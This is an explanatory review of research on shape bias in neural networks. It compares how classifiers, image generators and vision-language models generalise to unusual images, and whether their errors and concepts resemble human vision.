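By 2021, researchers could test networks trained on up to 940 million images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of unusual image, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs degraded by noise, blur or rotation. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, making 85,120 decisions in all.

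Standard networks trained on ImageNet were less accurate than people overall, but the best networks matched or beat people on most kinds of image. A larger training set helped more than a newer design. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on at least 14 million images outperformed a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. People might have done better with more time, and the largest training sets may have included pictures similar to some of the test images.

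Stronger adversarial training gave networks a higher shape bias but made them less robust to random damage. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees lowered these networks' accuracy by 50%.

The comparison also covered which images people and networks got wrong. Two observers with high accuracy will agree on most images even if their errors have nothing in common, so Geirhos and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

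error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a network agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 95% of images right. If their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of images. If half of each one's errors fall on the same images, they agree on 95%, and error consistency is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. If they never make errors on the same image, they still agree on 90%, but error consistency is slightly below zero.

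By this measure, most networks resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even when their designs and training objectives differed. On 12 of the 17 kinds of image, more accurate networks did not make errors that were more like people's. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. These five remove or disrupt fine surface detail, so a network may need to use cues closer to people's to do well on them. On the other 12, networks could apparently reach high accuracy using different cues from people.

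Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. In support of this, two networks of different designs trained on the same images made more similar errors than two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on restyled photographs. Two years later, Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed such evidence and called networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

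### One design trained in 48 ways

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet, to remove the effects of network design and extra data. The training methods differed and included adversarial training, restyling and many ways of altering the training images. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test with the same software and image preparation because they had found that published results often used inconsistent methods.

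The table shows seven of the networks. The last column gives accuracy under a weak adversarial attack that changes each pixel by at most about 0.2% of the brightness range.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Drawings | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| Many mixed alterations | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
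| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 44.4% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial, moderate | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 23.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial, strong | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |
| Restyled images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

Three of these networks have a shape bias between 0.51 and 0.54, but their accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 37.5% to 59.5%. The network with the modern recipe has a lower shape bias than the standard one and does better on every test.

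Across all 48 networks, a higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on drawings and similar images, and resistance to attack, peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the others, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on these images but not with resistance to image corruption. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias alone can't explain generalisation, though it might still help in combination with other properties.

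The negative correlation with ordinary accuracy doesn't mean that recognising shapes harms a network. Fifteen of the 48 networks belonged to the adversarial-training series, and strong adversarial training reduces accuracy while raising shape bias. Training only on restyled images has a similar effect, because the network never sees an ordinary photograph. The results are much better evidence against using shape bias to predict generalisation than against having networks rely on shape.

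### Where shape is the better cue

An average over ImageNet can hide differences between categories. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, selected 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of artefact. They trained some ResNet-50s on images that kept mainly shape, such as edge drawings, and others on images meant to keep texture, made by cutting photographs into tiles and shuffling the tiles.

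| Categories | Shape only, clean | Texture only, clean | Shape only, corrupted | Texture only, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Artefacts | 71% | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Texture worked slightly better for animals and shape much better for artefacts, especially on corrupted images. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because people define artefacts, such as cups, by their function, which is closely tied to shape. Shape should therefore be an unusually good cue for mugs. The networks trained on "texture" may also have used local shape, because the largest tiles were a quarter of the picture's width and could contain an animal's eye or a mug's whole handle.

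The same researchers then trained one network on a mixture of photographs and shape images, and another on a mixture of photographs and shuffled tiles. The network trained with shape images did better on corrupted images on average, scoring 45.6% against 41.3%, and had a large advantage under noise and frost. The network trained with tiles did better under all four kinds of blur and under elastic distortion, which warps the picture. It scored 50.8% against 44.2% under zoom blur, but led by only 0.3 points under defocus blur.

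A second experiment gave a similar pattern. One network trained on photographs with changed colours, and the other on photographs that had been shifted, slanted or rotated. The second network did much better under motion blur (66.9% against 50.9%). Qiu and colleagues attribute such results to blur and distortion damaging shape more than texture, but also note that the training alterations may resemble the test corruptions. A network trained on shifted mugs could cope better with motion blur without relying on texture. The same difficulty applies to Mummadi and colleagues' experiments with restyled images.

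The relationship can also depend on the task. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (2025) measured more than 60 networks, some of which classified whole images while others labelled every pixel. The two groups had similar shape biases, but shape bias was related to robustness differently in each group.

### A different measure of shape

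Doshi and colleagues found much stronger relationships when they replaced shape bias with the configural shape score, which counts how often a network names both animals made from the same rearranged pieces. Across their 86 networks, they compared both measures with four other tests:

| Other test | Correlation with configural shape score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under five kinds of noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
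| Reliance on the object instead of the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on where light and dark patterns lie in the image | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| The range of pattern sizes used to recognise objects | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The configural shape score accounts for about 66% of the variation in accuracy under noise, compared with 38% for shape bias. For reliance on the object, the figures are 58% and 10%. The differences between the two measures were statistically significant in all four tests. Of these two outcomes, only accuracy under noise measures generalisation directly, though a network that relies on the mug instead of the table should also do better when the mug is somewhere else.

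These results are compatible with those of Gavrikov and Keuper, partly because the two measures respond to different changes. Adversarial training and training on restyled images raise shape bias but barely change the configural shape score. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection included many networks trained in these ways, so a high shape bias often reflected less use of texture rather than better use of shape.

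Gavrikov and Keuper also kept design and training data the same across their networks, while Doshi and colleagues compared many designs, trained on anything from ImageNet to huge collections of captioned pictures. The correlation of 0.62 between shape bias and accuracy under noise could therefore come largely from differences in design and data.

The same doubt applies to the correlation of 0.81. The networks with the highest configural shape scores trained on very large collections, which could also have made them robust to noise. The anagrams are unfamiliar paintings, so a network that is good at recognising unusual pictures should do well on both tests. Doshi and colleagues' statistical test shows that one measure predicts better than the other, but it doesn't control for training data. Comparing networks with the same design and training data would be a stronger test, if their configural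 shape scores varied enough.

### Very large classifiers and image generators

Shape bias rose sharply in some of the largest networks. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained an image classifier with 22 billion adjustable weights on about 4 billion images. Three versions of it each did best on a different measure. One had the highest shape bias, at 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most earlier networks. Another, which took in smaller images, had the highest accuracy on the 17 kinds of unusual image, and a third made the most human-like errors.

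In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) classified images with three models that generate pictures from written descriptions. For the two diffusion models, they compared how well the model denoised an image under each label, much as Li, Kumar and Pathak did. For the third model, Parti, they directly calculated how probable the image was under each description, such as "a bad photo of a bottle".

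The table compares these programs with other networks. Accuracy is averaged over the 17 kinds of unusual image, and error consistency is measured against people.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| 22-billion-weight classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one wording per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
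| CLIP, 80 wordings per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Vision transformer, about 14 million images | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

The two CLIP rows are the clearest evidence that shape bias and generalisation can move in opposite directions. CLIP chooses the label whose description best matches the picture. Switching from one wording of each description to 80 lowered shape bias by 23 percentage points and raised accuracy by 16. Both rows use the same picture-processing network, so differences in training data can't explain the change.

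When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78% but cut accuracy to 43%. Noise hides fine patterns such as speckled glaze more than it hides a mug's outline, so training on noisy images probably explains much of the shape bias of diffusion models. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation. Imagen received pictures only 64 pixels wide, which lose fine texture, but Stable Diffusion used pictures 512 pixels wide and still reached a shape bias of 93%.

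Imagen's errors were the most human-like, although all three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. The generators differed from the classifiers in size, data and use of language, so we can't tell from this comparison whether learning to generate images caused the resemblance to people. Imagen's shape bias of 99% also doesn't show that it uses the position of a handle, because a cue-conflict image leaves most local shapes in place.

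### Vision-language models and the typical object

Users can tell a vision-language model which cue to use. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked them either to choose a label or to describe the picture. Average shape bias was 62% when the models chose labels and 64% when they wrote descriptions, much higher than for a standard ResNet-50 but far below people's 96%.

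Most of the models combined an image network, often a version of CLIP, with a language model that produced the answer. The image network passed on information about both shape and texture, but the language model's answer usually depended on one of them and was almost unaffected by the other. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers in only 18% of cases.

One model's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the share of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture changed little. Prompts generally moved models towards texture more easily than towards shape. In the original cue-conflict test, people told to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

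Gavrikov and colleagues used another language model to search for the most effective prompts, and they ran the search and the final test on the same images, so the range might be narrower on new images. Even so, a change of wording can alter a model's shape bias by more than 20 points without any new training. The researchers did not test whether the prompts also changed accuracy on noisy photographs or drawings, which would show more directly whether shape bias matters for generalisation.

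Learning what a category usually looks like can also cause a model to make mistakes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving an animal an extra leg, and asked vision-language models to count the parts. The models often gave the usual number instead of the number in the picture.

Such an error can come from a rule that works well on ordinary images. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 mugs have one handle and one has two, and a two-handled mug is 100 times as likely as a one-handled mug to produce a particular blurry view. Given that view, the odds that the mug has two handles are 100 to 999, or about one to ten, so "one handle" is still the better guess. But on a set of pictures altered to have two handles, the same rule would always be wrong. Category validity helps a model infer parts that the image doesn't show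 clearly, but a model that gives it too much weight will miss an unusual part that is plainly visible.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. A comparison by Kato, He and colleagues, published in September 2026, suggests that training with text had still not removed models' difficulty with overall shape.

### Do features become less human-like before they become more so?

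The results on scale are relevant to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of learning system will arrive at similar concepts because those concepts summarise the information useful for prediction. "Mug" might be one such concept, since anyone who knows an object is a mug can make a good guess about its handle, its open top and what people do with it.

Chris Olah has suggested that models may not progress smoothly towards human-like concepts as they become more capable. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, but moderately capable models use confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. More capable models use clearer, more human-like concepts, and models far beyond human ability may use concepts unfamiliar to people. People discussing this hypothesis give convolutional networks' preference for texture as an example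 of the middle stage.

Shape-bias scores partly fit this pattern. In the original cue-conflict test, AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, had a shape bias of 43%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. Modern training that raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy to 80% lowered its shape bias slightly further. The 22-billion-weight classifier later reached a shape bias of 87%.

The early part of the curve is doubtful, however, because AlexNet's high score probably doesn't reflect human-like use of shape. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet could learn to tell circles from squares but remained insensitive to how the pieces of an outline fitted together. The configural shape scores reported for individual networks also show no fall from an earlier, more human-like stage. They are near zero for networks that process only small windows of the picture, 17% for ResNet-50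 and 78% for the best transformers.

Error consistency doesn't clearly dip either. The standard ResNet-50 and the vision transformer trained on about 14 million images both score 0.21, although the transformer is 17 percentage points more accurate on unusual images. CLIP, the largest classifier and Imagen score somewhat higher. On the 12 kinds of image where Geirhos and colleagues' best networks outperformed people, greater accuracy did not make the networks' errors more like people's. That could be an early sign of the final stage, in which capable models use unfamiliar concepts, but it could equally mean that the networks used shortcuts in those tests.

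The later rise is better supported, but more capable models don't always show it. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs generalised better than the standard one but had the same shape bias, 0.21. Among three LLaVA-NeXT models with the same image network, the one with the largest language model had a slightly lower shape bias than the others. A model's training data may therefore matter as much as its capability. People see objects move and turn, whereas most image networks learn from separate still pictures. O'Connell and colleagues' experiments with several views of the same object support this explanation.
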